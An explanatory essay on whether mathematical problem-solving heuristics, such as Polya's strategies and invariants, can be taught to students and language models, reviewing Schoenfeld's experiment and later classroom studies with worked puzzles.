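# Can mathematical problem-solving heuristics be taught to AI models?

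## What is a problem-solving heuristic, and what would count as teaching one?

A problem-solving heuristic is a general strategy that often helps with a problem but does not guarantee a solution. Examples include drawing a figure, trying a simpler case and working backwards from the goal. Mathematicians have written about such strategies since antiquity, but the modern effort to teach them goes back largely to George Polya's *How to Solve It* (1945), a short book for teachers and students. Can a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, also acquire these strategies, and how would anyone know that it had?

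### Heuristics and algorithms

An algorithm is a procedure that gives the right answer every time someone follows it correctly. For example, a student who knows the quadratic formula can solve x² − 3x + 2 = 0 by substituting numbers for letters. Polya called such an exercise a routine problem because it takes care and patience but no judgement. A heuristic does not guarantee the right answer. Polya's later book *Mathematical Discovery* has an epigraph from Leibniz, who remarked that a method is perfect if we can prove beforehand that it will reach its aim. Polya did not expect to find such a method for all of mathematics, and in the 1945 book he called the hope for unfailing rules "an old philosophical dream".

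Rott (2015), in *Rethinking Heuristics*, found no generally accepted definition of a heuristic. Some researchers count algorithms as a dull kind of heuristic, while others define heuristics by contrast with algorithms. They also disagree about whether planning and checking count as heuristics. To see how much this matters, Rott invented nine short scenes in which three students work on three problems, and coded the students' 32 actions with the rulebooks of three earlier studies. Under one rulebook, 29 of the actions counted as heuristic, under another 23, and under Rott's own 16.

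The gap comes mostly from cases like this one. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Emma, a student, answers that the ball costs ten cents, then notices that the bat would cost only 90 cents more and corrects her answer to five cents. Two of the rulebooks count her check as a heuristic, while Rott's counts it as metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. The scenes are fictional, so the exact totals mean little. But if a study counts checks like Emma's as heuristics, its results can't show whether students learned new strategies or only learned to stop and check their work. Rott raises this doubt about a five-month training course for 37 eighth graders.

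It seems better to keep heuristics separate from control. Alan Schoenfeld, an education researcher who tested the teaching of named strategies in a controlled experiment, used "control" to mean choosing a strategy, monitoring progress and deciding when to change course. For example, a solver exercises control by dropping a heuristic such as working backwards after noticing that ten minutes of it haven't helped.

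### Polya's phases and strategies

Polya divided problem solving into four phases. The solver first understands the problem well enough to state the unknown, the data and the condition that links them. The solver then devises a plan, which Polya considered the main achievement, and carries it out, checking each step. Finally, the solver looks back at the finished solution and asks whether the result could be reached another way and whether the method would work on other problems.

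Real solvers do not go through these phases in order. Rott (2022), in *Pólya's influence on (my) research*, argues that Pólya knew this and meant the sequence as a guide for learners rather than a description of behaviour. Later models of problem solving let the solver move back and forth between phases, and one merges planning with execution because observers can hardly tell them apart. Rott also reports that practically all future mathematics teachers in Germany are taught the four steps at university, but often superficially, with nothing beyond the steps themselves.

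The strategies have more content. Polya illustrates working backwards with a puzzle in which a person must bring exactly six quarts of water from a river using two unmarked pails, one of nine quarts and one of four. Most people pour back and forth, hoping to reach six. Polya starts from the end, with six quarts in the large pail. The person could get there from a full large pail by pouring out exactly three quarts, which is possible if the small pail already holds one. One quart remains in the large pail after filling the small pail from it twice. Reversing these steps gives the solution: fill the large pail, use the small pail to remove four quarts twice, pour the last quart into the small pail, refill the large pail, and top up the small pail from it.

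Many conjectures come from trying special cases. The sums 1, 1 + 8, 1 + 8 + 27 and 1 + 8 + 27 + 64 equal 1, 9, 36 and 100, which are the squares of 1, 3, 6 and 10. The numbers 1, 3, 6 and 10 are the running totals of 1, 2, 3 and 4. These cases suggest that the sum of the first n cubes is always the square of 1 + 2 + ... + n, but they do not prove it. Polya, who thought it a serious fault to pass off a plausible argument as a proof, proves it separately.

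Other strategies bring in something from outside the problem. To find the sphere through the four corners of a tetrahedron, one can recall a related problem, finding the circle through the three corners of a triangle, and replace the perpendicular bisectors of the sides with the perpendicular bisecting planes of the edges. To find the diagonal of a room from its length, width and height, one can add an auxiliary element, a right triangle whose hypotenuse is that diagonal and whose legs are the height and the diagonal of the floor. Pythagoras' theorem then gives the floor's diagonal and, from it, the room's.

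The solver can also change the problem itself. To construct a trapezoid from its four sides, Polya extends the shorter parallel side until it equals the longer one. The figure becomes a parallelogram, and the added piece is a triangle with three known sides, which can be constructed directly. Sometimes a more general problem is easier. To find a plane that passes through a given line and cuts an octahedron into two equal volumes, it helps to consider any solid with a centre of symmetry, because the plane must then pass through that centre.

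Polya's evidence that these strategies help was his own experience as a mathematician and teacher; he ran no experiments. He also said that the strategies were common sense, and that every sane person with enough interest in a problem uses them anyway. If people already work backwards when they look for lost keys, for example, then learning the name of the strategy may add very little.

### One problem in full

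Polya's dictionary of heuristics has no entry for the strategy of looking for an invariant, a quantity or property that stays the same under every allowed move in a problem. But one of his puzzles depends on an invariant. It asks for a set of whole numbers that use each digit from 0 to 9 exactly once and add up to 100. If such a set exists and its tens digits add up to t, then its units digits add up to 45 − t, because all ten digits add up to 45. The whole set then adds up to 10t + 45 − t, or 9(t + 5), which is a multiple of 9 however the digits are arranged. Since 100 is not a multiple of 9, the puzzle has no solution.

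A cleaner example, given here with ten numbers, comes from *Miniproject for Chapter 1, Section 7* (2010), a class assignment at Minnesota State University Moorhead. Someone writes the numbers 1 to 10 on a board. A move consists of erasing any two numbers on the board, a and b, and writing their difference, |a − b|. Each move leaves one number fewer, so after nine moves a single number remains. Must it be odd?

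A natural way to start is to play the game. Pairing neighbours (1 with 2, 3 with 4 and so on) leaves five 1s, which reduce to a final 1. Another game sets the 10 aside, reduces the other nine numbers to 1 in the same way and ends with 10 − 1 = 9. The last number can vary, so there is no single value to predict, but it is odd in both games.

The sum of the numbers on the board is odd after every move. It starts at 1 + 2 + ... + 10 = 55, which is odd. Each move replaces two numbers a and b, where a ≥ b, with a − b. This lowers the sum by (a + b) − (a − b) = 2b, which is even, so the sum stays odd. When one number remains, that number is the sum, so it is odd.

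The invariant here is whether the sum is odd or even, since the sum itself keeps falling. The argument also covers every other length of list. The numbers 1 to 2n have a starting sum of n(2n + 1), which is odd exactly when n is odd, and that explains the condition in the original assignment. *Invariants*, a chapter of the University of Western Australia's competition training notes, solves the puzzle for 1 to 1998 by tracking how many odd numbers are on the board. Two evens or two odds give an even number, and one of each gives an odd number, so the count of odd numbers either stays the same or drops by two. The count starts at 999, so it is always odd.

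### The name, the skill and the judgement

Someone who studies the board puzzle may learn the name of a strategy, "look for an invariant", and be able to repeat it in an examination. They may also learn to carry it out by picking a promising quantity, working out how a move affects it and drawing the conclusion. Knowing when to use the strategy is a separate skill. No sum appears in the puzzle, so the idea should come from a pattern in the question, which describes a long series of free choices and then asks for something that holds whatever choices are made.

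*Heuristics*, a University of Dundee course page, explains why a heuristic's name alone is of little use. Each heuristic is a label for a family of devices and is too vague to apply directly, so the solver has to choose one device and break it down into steps he or she can perform. A second problem in the Western Australian notes shows how wide such a family can be. The polynomials x² + x and x² + 2 are on a board, and Sue may write on it the sum, difference or product of any two polynomials already there. She can never write x, because both starting polynomials equal 6 when x is 2, so everything she can produce has a value at 2 that is a multiple of 6, whereas x has the value 2. The label is the same as in the number puzzle, but a student who had learned only to check odd and even would be stuck. Carrying out a strategy often takes knowledge of the subject too, in this case some comfort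 with divisibility.

Polya himself emphasized judgement. He wrote that the student who profits most from his list is the one who can finally put to himself "the right question in the right moment". This also responds to the worry about common sense, since a good teacher might teach students when to use a strategy rather than the strategy itself. Whether teachers can do this is an empirical question.

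### Transfer

Transfer is the use of what one has learned on new problems. It is near when the new problems resemble those the learner practised and far when they do not. After a lesson on the numbers 1 to 10, solving the version with 1998 numbers is near transfer, and solving the problem about Sue's polynomials is far transfer. *Heuristic education*, a teaching page from the Technical University of Darmstadt, uses the word only for cases where smart solvers recognise the structure of a problem and apply a familiar procedure in a context that may be very different.

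How far a problem lies from practice depends on the learner. Rott points out that the same task can be a real problem for one student and routine for another. This is a serious difficulty with language models, because their training text may cover much of the public web, including pages like the Western Australian one, which prints the solution in full. A puzzle that looks unfamiliar to the experimenter may already be familiar to the model.

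### Acting on a language model

Polya's ideas reached computer science early, but in 1981 the computer scientist Allen Newell complained that nobody had built a system on them, describing his field's attitude as "Polya revered and Polya ignored" (quoted in Rott). Building one is much easier with language models, because a person can give them Polya's advice in ordinary English.

Prompting changes only the text that a model receives. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its behaviour, stay the same. A prompt can name a strategy, include worked examples or ask for a chain of thought, which is the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer.

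Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on chosen example texts, such as several thousand solutions that use invariants. Fine-tuning may start from a base model, which has so far learned only to predict text.

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights through reward. A common form in mathematics is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts a problem, a program checks the final answer, and training makes whatever led to a correct answer more likely. Developers use it to produce reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering. RLVR is attractive because nobody has to show the model a strategy, but the check can be crude. The right answer to the board puzzle is "odd", so a model that guesses between odd and even will be rewarded half the time.

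Search does not change a model's weights. It generates many candidate steps or solutions and keeps those that pass a check or score well. For example, a program could play every possible game with the numbers 1 to 10 and find that each one ends on an odd number. This would prove the result for those ten numbers without the programmer or the program considering their sum.

Eliciting a strategy means bringing out an ability the model already has, usually with a prompt. A model has been taught a strategy when training has changed its weights so that it uses the strategy without being told. Polya made much the same distinction for classrooms. He gave the teacher's questions two aims, helping the student with the problem at hand and developing the student's ability to solve future problems alone. A teacher who asks "Do you know a related problem?" and gets a good answer has achieved the first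 aim. The distinction is hard to apply to models because a little fine-tuning may only make a model do more often what it could already do.

### A fair test

Polya compared solving problems to swimming, which people learn by imitating others and by practising. If he was right, a class taught heuristics for a term will improve even if the heuristics contribute nothing, because its students have spent the term solving problems. In a fair test, two groups therefore get the same problems, time and worked solutions, but a teacher names and explains the strategies to only one. For models, equal time means equal computation in training and the same number and length of attempts at the test, since a model given ten tries will beat the same model given one.

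The test problems matter as much as the comparison. Routine exercises are unsuitable because a learner can solve them by copying the last example. If a problem includes a hint such as "find an invariant", a correct answer shows that the learner can carry out the strategy but doesn't test whether they would have chosen it. Counting the heuristics a learner seems to use is a poor substitute for counting solved problems, because the counts depend heavily on the rules for identifying heuristics. The standard for both students and models is whether they pick the right strategy unprompted on an unfamiliar problem and solve it correctly.

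## What happened when students were taught named strategies in a controlled experiment?

*Explicit Heuristic Training as a Variable in Problem-Solving Performance* (Schoenfeld, 1979) describes an experiment that came close to a fair test of teaching named strategies. Schoenfeld gave seven university students the same practice problems, time and solutions, but told only four of them which strategies the solutions used. The sample was very small, but the study still matters because Schoenfeld followed each student's reasoning closely and because later researchers have relied on it, including in at least one attempt to train heuristics into a language model.

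### Seven students and twenty problems

The students were volunteers at the University of California, Berkeley, all in the later years of science or mathematics degrees. Schoenfeld randomly assigned four of them to learn the strategies by name. Each student worked alone and thought aloud. Everyone took a pretest of five problems and a posttest of five different ones, with up to 20 minutes per problem.

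Between the pretest and the posttest, students attended five sessions over two weeks and worked on 20 practice problems, including the five from the pretest. They spent up to 15 minutes on each problem, then read a written solution and listened to a taped explanation. Schoenfeld used tapes to keep his own enthusiasm from favouring one group, and colleagues who listened to both sets heard no difference in clarity or energy.

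Schoenfeld had chosen the problems to fit five strategies, with four practice problems and one posttest problem for each:

- Draw a diagram.
- If the problem contains a whole number n, calculate the first few cases, look for a pattern and prove it by induction, that is, by showing that each case leads to the next.
- Argue by contradiction, assuming that the claim is false and deriving something impossible, or prove the equivalent statement "if not Y, then not X" in place of "if X, then Y".
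- Solve a similar problem with fewer variables.
- Set subgoals, so that part of the answer leads to the rest.

The taught students heard a ten-minute tape about these strategies at their first session. The solutions they were given also included notes that pointed out each strategy as it was used. One practice problem asks for the sum 1/(1 × 2) + 1/(2 × 3) + ... + 1/(n(n + 1)). The first few totals are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5, which suggests the formula n/(n + 1). Induction confirms it, because adding the next term gives (n + 1)/(n + 2). Both groups saw this calculation, but only the taught group saw notes beside it telling them to notice the whole number n, calculate small cases, guess the formula and verify it.

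Every five minutes during the posttest, the students heard a reminder to stop, look over their work and decide whether to continue in the same direction. Schoenfeld used the reminders so that managing their work badly would not hide what students had learned. The students who had been taught the strategies had the list in front of them throughout, and their reminder also told them to look at it.

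### The scores

| Student | Group | Solved on pretest | Solved on posttest | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Untaught | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | Untaught | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| 3 | Untaught | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | Taught | 2 | 5 | +3 |
| 5 | Taught | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| 6 | Taught | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| 7 | Taught | 0 | 2 | +2 |

The four taught students made the four largest gains, averaging 2.25 problems, while the three untaught students gained none. There are 35 ways to choose four students out of seven, so if the teaching had made no difference, the chance of this result would have been 1 in 35, or about 3%.

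That figure depends on counting gains. The taught group started lower, and two of its members finished with two problems solved, the same as two untaught students. On final scores, 6 of the 35 possible groupings would favour the taught group as strongly as the actual one did, which is a 17% chance. Gains are a sensible measure when students start at different levels, but a student who solved nothing the first time has more room to improve. Schoenfeld also counted attempts that needed only another five or ten minutes. With those included, the taught group's average gain is still 2.25 problems, and the untaught group's rises to a third of a problem.

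The effect was clearest for induction. On the posttest, students had to find how many subsets a set of n elements has. Sets with 0, 1, 2 and 3 elements have 1, 2, 4 and 8 subsets, which suggests 2ⁿ, and the pattern continues because each new element can be added to or left out of every existing subset, doubling the total. All four taught students solved this problem and none of the three untaught students did. The untaught students did not try small values of n, although they had seen four problems solved that way and could later quote some of the practice problems almost word for word.

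Two other strategies showed no clear effect. For contradiction, the students had to prove that two whole numbers have only one greatest common divisor. Some saw nothing to prove, and the groups did about equally well. For subgoals, they had to prove that the product of three consecutive whole numbers is divisible by six, which they could do by proving divisibility by two and by three separately. Schoenfeld concluded that the instruction in subgoals had been inadequate, and that it was "at best naive" to expect the skill to transfer after so few practice problems. A likely reason for the difference is that a letter n in a problem is an easy cue to spot, while there is no such visible cue for setting a subgoal.

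### The inequality with four variables

The posttest opened with an inequality. If p, q, r and s are positive numbers, prove that

(p² + 1)(q² + 1)(r² + 1)(s² + 1) / (pqrs) ≥ 16.

The left side is a product of four fractions of the form (x² + 1)/x, so it is enough to prove that (x² + 1)/x ≥ 2 for every positive x. Since (x − 1)² is never negative, x² + 1 ≥ 2x, and dividing by x gives the result. The product of the four fractions is therefore at least 16. Multiplying out the numerator instead gives sixteen terms and no obvious next step.

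Three of the four taught students solved the problem. Student 4 immediately called it "a fewer variable problem", worked on a two-variable version for about eight minutes, then switched to one variable and finished four minutes later. Student 5 went down the list of strategies, rejected diagrams, induction and contradiction, then tried fewer variables and had a solution before the first reminder. Student 7 spent the first eight minutes trying to disprove the claim and ran out of time.

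Student 6 had practised the right strategy and had the list on the desk, but she started by multiplying out. At the five-minute reminder she stopped, looked at the list, chose the right strategy and soon solved the problem. The diagram problem asks how many solutions a pair of equations has as a number a varies. The equations describe two crossing lines and a circle, so a sketch makes the answer much easier to see. One student was working through faulty algebra when the reminder came, said "Oh, sure: draw a diagram" and went on to solve it. Schoenfeld thought that the taught group would not have found several of its solutions without the reminders, and he later built a theory of problem solving in which such failures of control play a large part.

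None of the untaught students solved the inequality. Students 2 and 3 multiplied out and spent more than 15 minutes looking for a clever factorisation. Student 1 saw within seconds that she needed (p² + 1)/p ≥ 2. She then tried to prove it by induction, which doesn't work for numbers that need not be whole, and ended with an accurate sketch of a graph but no proof. She said she had worked out the strategy herself by noticing how the practice solutions handled problems with many variables. Practice alone can therefore teach the strategy, though it did so for only one of the three students.

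This was near transfer, because the pretest had included another inequality in four variables, which the students later saw solved during practice: for numbers between 0 and 1, (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)(1 − d) ≥ 1 − a − b − c − d. The solver again starts with fewer variables: (1 − a)(1 − b) = 1 − a − b + ab, which is at least 1 − a − b. Multiplying by (1 − c) and then by (1 − d) extends the result to four variables.

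Schoenfeld (1982), in *Recent Advances in Mathematics Education*, describes a problem where the same strategy is much harder to use. Let a, b and c be positive numbers, and show that a(1 − b), b(1 − c) and c(1 − a) cannot all be greater than 1/4. The two-variable version looks promising, but Schoenfeld found no easy way to solve it. The one-variable version looks irrelevant but leads to a proof. It shows that a(1 − a) is never more than 1/4, because it equals 1/4 − (a − 1/2)². The product of the three original terms can be regrouped as a(1 − a) × b(1 − b) × c(1 − c). If a, b and c are all less than 1, this product is at most 1/64, whereas three terms greater than 1/4 would have a product greater than 1/64. If any of the numbers is 1 or more, one of the original terms is zero or negative, so the three terms cannot all be greater than 1/4.

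The strategy's name alone gives little help, as with invariants. Schoenfeld points out that a solver has to think of the strategy, invent simpler problems, choose the right one, solve it and then work out how to use its method or result. The 1979 posttest did not show whether the taught students could do all this on a problem less like the ones they had practised.

### What else the taught group received

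Schoenfeld concluded that teachers need to label such strategies and explain their use if students are to use them. The scores are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because the taught students received more than labels and explanations. They practised one strategy per session, while the untaught students got the same problems in scrambled order. Solving four induction problems in a row makes it easier to see what they have in common. The taught students also kept the list of strategies during the posttest and were reminded to consult it.

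Each of these could account for part of the gap. The list matters most, because it let students choose among five options instead of working out what to do on their own, and student 5 used it that way. The equivalent for a language model would be a test with the list of strategies in the prompt. Schoenfeld distinguished whether students can transfer a strategy from whether they will do so in unconstrained circumstances, and he thought the experiment gave an encouraging answer only to the first question. On the second, he wrote that students must learn when to use strategies as well as how.

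### A German replication without the reminders

Rott and Gawlick (2014), in *Explizites oder implizites Heurismentraining*, also objected that Schoenfeld had no group that took both tests without any training, so he could not tell how much the practice itself helped or whether the two tests were equally hard. They repeated the experiment in 2009 with student teachers of mathematics in a problem-solving course at the University of Hannover.

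Each student took a pretest, three weekly training sessions and a posttest. Each test had five problems and lasted 90 minutes. In every session the students worked alone on five problems and then compared their work with model solutions. One group also received a list of five strategies with short descriptions, and boxes in the margins of its solutions marked where each strategy was used. These were the only differences between the groups, which got the same problems in each session. Nobody interrupted the posttest.

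Rott and Gawlick kept two of Schoenfeld's strategies, drawing a figure and reducing the number of variables. They thought induction and contradiction were too specialised and subgoals too general, so they replaced them with trying special cases, working backwards and dropping a condition. For comparison, nine students from another course took both tests three weeks apart with no training.

| Group | Students | Pretest | Posttest | Change |
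|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice and named strategies | 9 | 12.83 | 16.72 | +3.89 |
| Practice only | 10 | 11.45 | 11.05 | −0.40 |
| No training | 9 | 16.00 | 12.06 | −3.94 |

The figures are average points, out of a maximum of 43 on the pretest and 40 on the posttest. Seven of the nine students who learned the named strategies improved. In the practice-only group, five improved and five got worse. The difference between the two groups' gains was statistically significant, and Rott and Gawlick put the effect size at 0.79, medium to large by the usual convention. They estimated that four points equaled between half a problem and a whole one, so the gain was smaller than the two-problem gain in Schoenfeld's study.

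This is better evidence than Schoenfeld's that naming the strategies helps, since reminders and the order of problems cannot explain the difference. But Rott and Gawlick gave points for steps towards a solution, including steps that are themselves uses of a heuristic. One problem asks students to construct a square inside a triangle, with two corners on the base and one on each of the other sides. One of its nine points was for sketching the finished figure, and another was for planning to start with a square that has corners on only two sides of the triangle. A student who had just learned to draw figures and drop conditions could earn both points and get no further. Rott and Gawlick chose this method because students may use more heuristics without finishing more problems, and an all-or-nothing count would miss that. The extra points are therefore stronger evidence that students used the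 strategies than that they solved more problems.

The effect of practice alone is less certain. Rott and Gawlick took the untrained group's drop of almost four points as a sign that the posttest was harder. If it was, the practice-only group's steady scores would suggest that practice helped. But the untrained students came from a different course and had the highest pretest scores, so their scores were likely to fall somewhat on any second test. Rott and Gawlick also call the practice-only group's advantage over the untrained group significant, but a t-test on the published averages and standard deviations gives a value of about 1.6, below the usual threshold for significance.

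Rott and Gawlick had planned to compare pairs of students with equal pretest results, but only five pairs remained after many students dropped out, so they compared the whole groups instead. They also did not check whether students tried the problems before reading the solutions. As in Schoenfeld's study, each test had one problem for each practised strategy, so this study also measured near transfer.

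### Teaching students when to use a method

Schoenfeld had also tested whether students in an ordinary calculus course could be taught to choose the right integration technique. Integration suits this experiment because it has fewer than a dozen important techniques, all of them algorithms. Most students can carry out each technique when they know which one to use, but they often choose badly when a test leaves the choice to them. In a class that Schoenfeld did not teach, half of the students received a strategy for choosing among the techniques, based on how experts choose. The other half studied as usual with the textbook's miscellaneous exercises.

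The students with the strategy did significantly better on the test, although they studied for an average of 7.1 hours and the others for 8.8. They had received no extra training in the techniques. This is good evidence that teachers can teach students to choose a technique, at least when the options are few and clearly defined. Mathematical problem solving in general has many more options, and each is harder to apply.

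For general problem solving, Schoenfeld built a semester-long course to teach first-year college students to solve problems as experts do. It teaches individual heuristics in detail, along with a plan for choosing among them. The plan mostly follows the order of Polya's four phases, but a student who gets stuck turns to exploration, trying equivalent problems, then slightly modified ones, then broadly modified ones. The plan is meant to keep students from wasting time on unpromising approaches, as student 6 did for her first five minutes.

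Schoenfeld reported in 1982 that students on the course had become better than a control group at solving problems and at thinking of plausible approaches. He gave no scores and did not say how the control group had spent the semester, so readers cannot judge the size of the effect or know whether both groups had the same practice.

He also gave students 32 problems and asked them to group those that seemed related. One problem asks for a proof that two different nonparallel lines meet in only one point, another asks how many lines one can draw through pairs of 22 points, and another asks for a proof that a function has only one inverse. A beginner may pair the two problems about lines, while a mathematician is more likely to pair the two uniqueness proofs, since contradiction is a natural approach to both. The greatest common divisor problem, on which the 1979 training had made no clear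 difference, belongs with those two proofs.

For each pair of problems, Schoenfeld counted how many students had grouped them together, and compared the counts before and after the course with those from a control group. One advantage over the 1979 posttest is that nobody gives the students a list of strategies or tells them to look for a strategy. But a student can recognise that a problem calls for proof by contradiction and still fail to find the proof. Schoenfeld reported clear differences between the course and control groups and called the preliminary results encouraging, though he had not yet finished the analysis or compared the students' groupings with those of experts.

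## Does teaching heuristics work in ordinary classrooms?

Students who spend months learning heuristics at school usually come to use them more, and tend to improve on problems like those they practised. It is harder to show that the heuristics caused the improvement. Schoenfeld could give two groups nearly identical lessons on tape, but a school class has its own teacher and learns other mathematics at the same time. Most of the classroom studies also compared students only with their own earlier scores. The largest body of evidence is on narrower instruction that teaches pupils to recognise common types of word problem.

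### Naming strategies in everyday lessons

*Heuristic literacy development and its relation to mathematical achievements* (Koichu, Berman and Moore, 2007) describes a five-month experiment with 37 students in two eighth-grade classes. The teachers kept to the normal algebra and geometry curriculum, but named strategies and pointed out when the same one came up in different topics. In the opening game, students heard the steps a mouse had taken through a four-by-four maze to reach some cheese, and had to work out where it started. Some reversed the steps from the cheese. Others guessed a starting square, followed the route and shifted the whole path when it missed. The students named these methods themselves ("from the end to the beginning", "to guess and fix") and used the names in later lessons.

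A geometry lesson shows how the teachers tried to get students to use an idea from one problem in the next. The class had to prove that d² = ab + c² in a trapezoid with parallel sides a and b, two equal sides c and a diagonal d. A perpendicular from one end of the shorter parallel side makes a right triangle with d as its hypotenuse. The base of this triangle is (a + b)/2 and the square of its height is c² − ((b − a)/2)², so Pythagoras' theorem gives d² = ab + c². The teacher then asked for the altitude to the longest side of a triangle with sides 9, 10 and 17. The altitude again makes two right triangles. If it cuts the long side into x and 17 − x, then x² + h² = 100 and (17 − x)² + h² = 81, which gives h = 72/17, or about 4.2. Although the class had just finished the trapezoid proof, only two students solved the triangle problem without help.

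The students thought aloud while working on three problems at the start, middle and end of the experiment, and they also took the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college admission test. On average they used more heuristics and scored higher on the SAT by the end. Those who gained most on one measure tended to gain on the other, and the weakest students gained most on both. But eighth graders who study algebra and geometry for five months should do better on the SAT anyway. Students who start with unusually low scores also tend to move up on a second test, because some of them had a bad day the first time.

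Kantowski's 1974 study was even smaller. She trained eight ninth graders for five months and, as Rott describes it, split them into a more successful and a less successful half. The more successful half used more heuristics aimed at the goal of the problem, and the students used more of them as their problem solving improved. Kantowski alone coded all the recordings, and students earned part of their success score for devising a plan. With four students in each half and no untrained group, the study shows at most that good problem solvers use heuristics. They may do so because they know more mathematics.

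### Which strategies pupils picked up

*Problem Solving in School Mathematics Based on Heuristic Strategies* (Novotná et al., 2014) examined strategies separately. Teachers in four Czech classes worked through about 30 problems with their pupils over three months. Two classes of 13-year-olds (26 and 28 pupils) learned to use analogy, work backwards, guess and correct, and try values systematically. Two classes of 18-year-olds (19 and 11 students) learned to reformulate a problem, solve it with a drawing, and use graphs of functions. All four classes took short tests before and after.

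Pupils picked up some of these strategies quickly. Use of the two strategies based on trying values grew by 30%, and use of graphs by 50%. Almost all the solutions that used them in the final test were correct. Pupils also worked backwards more often, but they made no significant progress with analogy, reformulation or drawing, which Novotná and her co-workers attributed to the short time.

Two of the problems suggest another reason. In one, pupils have to find two consecutive odd numbers whose product is 323. They can start without any insight into the problem by trying 11 × 13, which is too small, then 21 × 23, which is too large, and reach 17 × 19 after a few more attempts. In the other, they have to decide whether 125/126 or 124/125 is greater. A good reformulation is to imagine two equal pizzas, one cut into 126 slices and the other into 125, and remove a slice from each. The slice from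 the first pizza is smaller, so more of that pizza remains and 125/126 is greater. But to think of the pizzas, a pupil must first see that the missing pieces are easier to compare than the fractions.

The same researchers then taught three more classes for 16 months, again without a comparison class. The pupils solved more of the test problems at the end than at the start, but they were also 16 months older, so the teaching may not have caused the improvement.

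### Eighteen months in Hannover

Brockmann-Behnsen and Rott (2017), in *Probleme durch ein systematisches explizites Training erfolgreicher lösen*, used a comparison class. Brockmann-Behnsen, a teacher at a selective secondary school in Hannover, trained one of his own classes from August 2011 to January 2013, starting in eighth grade. A colleague taught the comparison class, which had the same emphasis on mathematics and science. Because the classes differed in their earlier marks, the researchers compared 21 pupils from each, matched mainly on four years of marks in mathematics and German.

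The training took 21 of about 170 lessons and covered seven units, each with its own heuristics. For the unit on angles in circles, the heuristic was to draw an auxiliary line. Pupils first wrote down where they had already used such lines and why the lines had helped. They then worked on a puzzle from outside the curriculum. One sheet of paper lies on an identical one, so that a long edge of the top sheet runs from a corner of the lower sheet to its opposite long side. Pupils had to decide whether the top sheet covers more than half of the lower one. Two auxiliary lines divide the lower sheet into three rectangles. The top sheet covers half of two of them and all of the third, so it covers more than half. In the normal lessons that followed, pupils used auxiliary lines with fewer and fewer hints.

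The researchers scored each test answer from 0 (no useful start) to 3 (a correct, properly explained solution). The table gives the median scores on the geometry problems they used to compare the classes.

| Problem | Date | Trained class | Comparison class | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhombus | August 2011 (before training) | 1 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Angle | August 2011 (before training) | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
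| Rhombus | November 2012 | 2 | 1 | 0.026 |
| Angle | November 2012 | 3 | 2 | 0.0006 |
| Problem from an international test | November 2012 | 2 | 2 | 0.16 |
| Variant of another international problem | June 2014 | 2 | 1 | 0.003 |

The result for the angle problem is strong. A randomly chosen trained pupil would score better than a randomly chosen pupil from the other group about 80% of the time, counting ties as half. The rhombus result is weaker than it looks, because the later p-values come from one-sided tests, which count only differences in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.05, on the border of significance. The last result is the most encouraging, since the trained pupils were still ahead almost a year and a half after the training ended.

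These problems were close to what the training covered. The shortest solution to the angle problem is to draw an auxiliary line parallel to two lines in the figure, which splits the unknown angle into two parts that match the given angles. Pupils had also seen the same problem in the pretest, although the teacher never discussed it in class. Four of the 21 training lessons were about writing proofs in two columns, and the scoring rewarded explanations, so some of the gain may come from better writing. Some pupils didn't need the training. Before it began, one of them had solved the angle problem by imagining a pentagon. He measured its angles and got a total of 404 degrees, which he doubted. He noticed that the total rises by 180 degrees from a triangle to a quadrilateral, and continued the pattern to the correct 540.

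The trained pupils showed no gain on ordinary schoolwork. In the statewide test of March 2012, they averaged 20.65 points out of 34 and the comparison pupils 22.19, but the difference was not significant. The test is too weak to support Brockmann-Behnsen and Rott's conclusion that the training did not come at the expense of the regular curriculum, which had worried some parents. With about 20 pupils in each group, the results are compatible with a loss of four points as well as a small gain, and the pupils took the test only seven months into the training.

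Brockmann-Behnsen was both the researcher and the teacher, and he and Rott scored the answers themselves. They point out that the same two teachers had taught these classes the year before, and that the matched pupils did equally well on the pretest. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that he was the better teacher in general, but he may still have put more effort into lessons he had designed and wanted to succeed. The comparison class also did some problem solving, as the curriculum requires, but less, so the study cannot separate the effect of the heuristics from the effect of extra practice.

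A further problem is that pupils in one class share a teacher, a timetable and each other's ideas, so their scores are not independent. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of pupils by 1 + (n − 1)r, where n is the number of pupils per class and r is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. If r were 0.15, 21 pupils from one class would provide about as much information as five pupils from different classes. Matching on earlier marks reduces the problem, but the published p-values were calculated as if pupils' scores were independent, so they are too low.

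According to Brockmann-Behnsen and Rott's summary, Collet (2009) trained teachers, who then taught their own seventh- and eighth-grade classes for a school year. Each class learned problem solving, self-regulation (planning and checking their own work), both, or neither. All three trained groups improved significantly. On problem-solving tasks, the classes that had learned problem solving did better than those that had learned only self-regulation, and the difference was still there a year later. This suggests that researchers do not have to teach the lessons themselves. But there were only four classes in each grade, so a few good teachers could have changed the result.

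### Working backwards to the wrong answer

Some pupils learn to choose a strategy without learning to finish the problem. *Low-achieving secondary students learn mathematical problem solving* (Herold-Blasius and Rott, 2022) reports on a study of 162 German pupils aged 11 to 14 who worked on problems regularly for nine months. When they got stuck, the pupils could use "strategy keys", key-shaped cards with one heuristic on each. The paper describes in detail three pairs of low achievers filmed at the start and end of the study.

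At the start, the pairs worked on this problem: A man carries apples through seven gates, and at each gate a guard takes half of them and one more. He has one apple left. How many did he have? One pair combined the numbers in the text and got 7 × 7 + 7 + 1 = 57. Another pair chose the right strategy, working backwards, but at each gate they doubled the number of apples and then added one, and got 255. They should have added one before doubling, which gives 4, 10, 22, 46, 94, 190 and finally 382.

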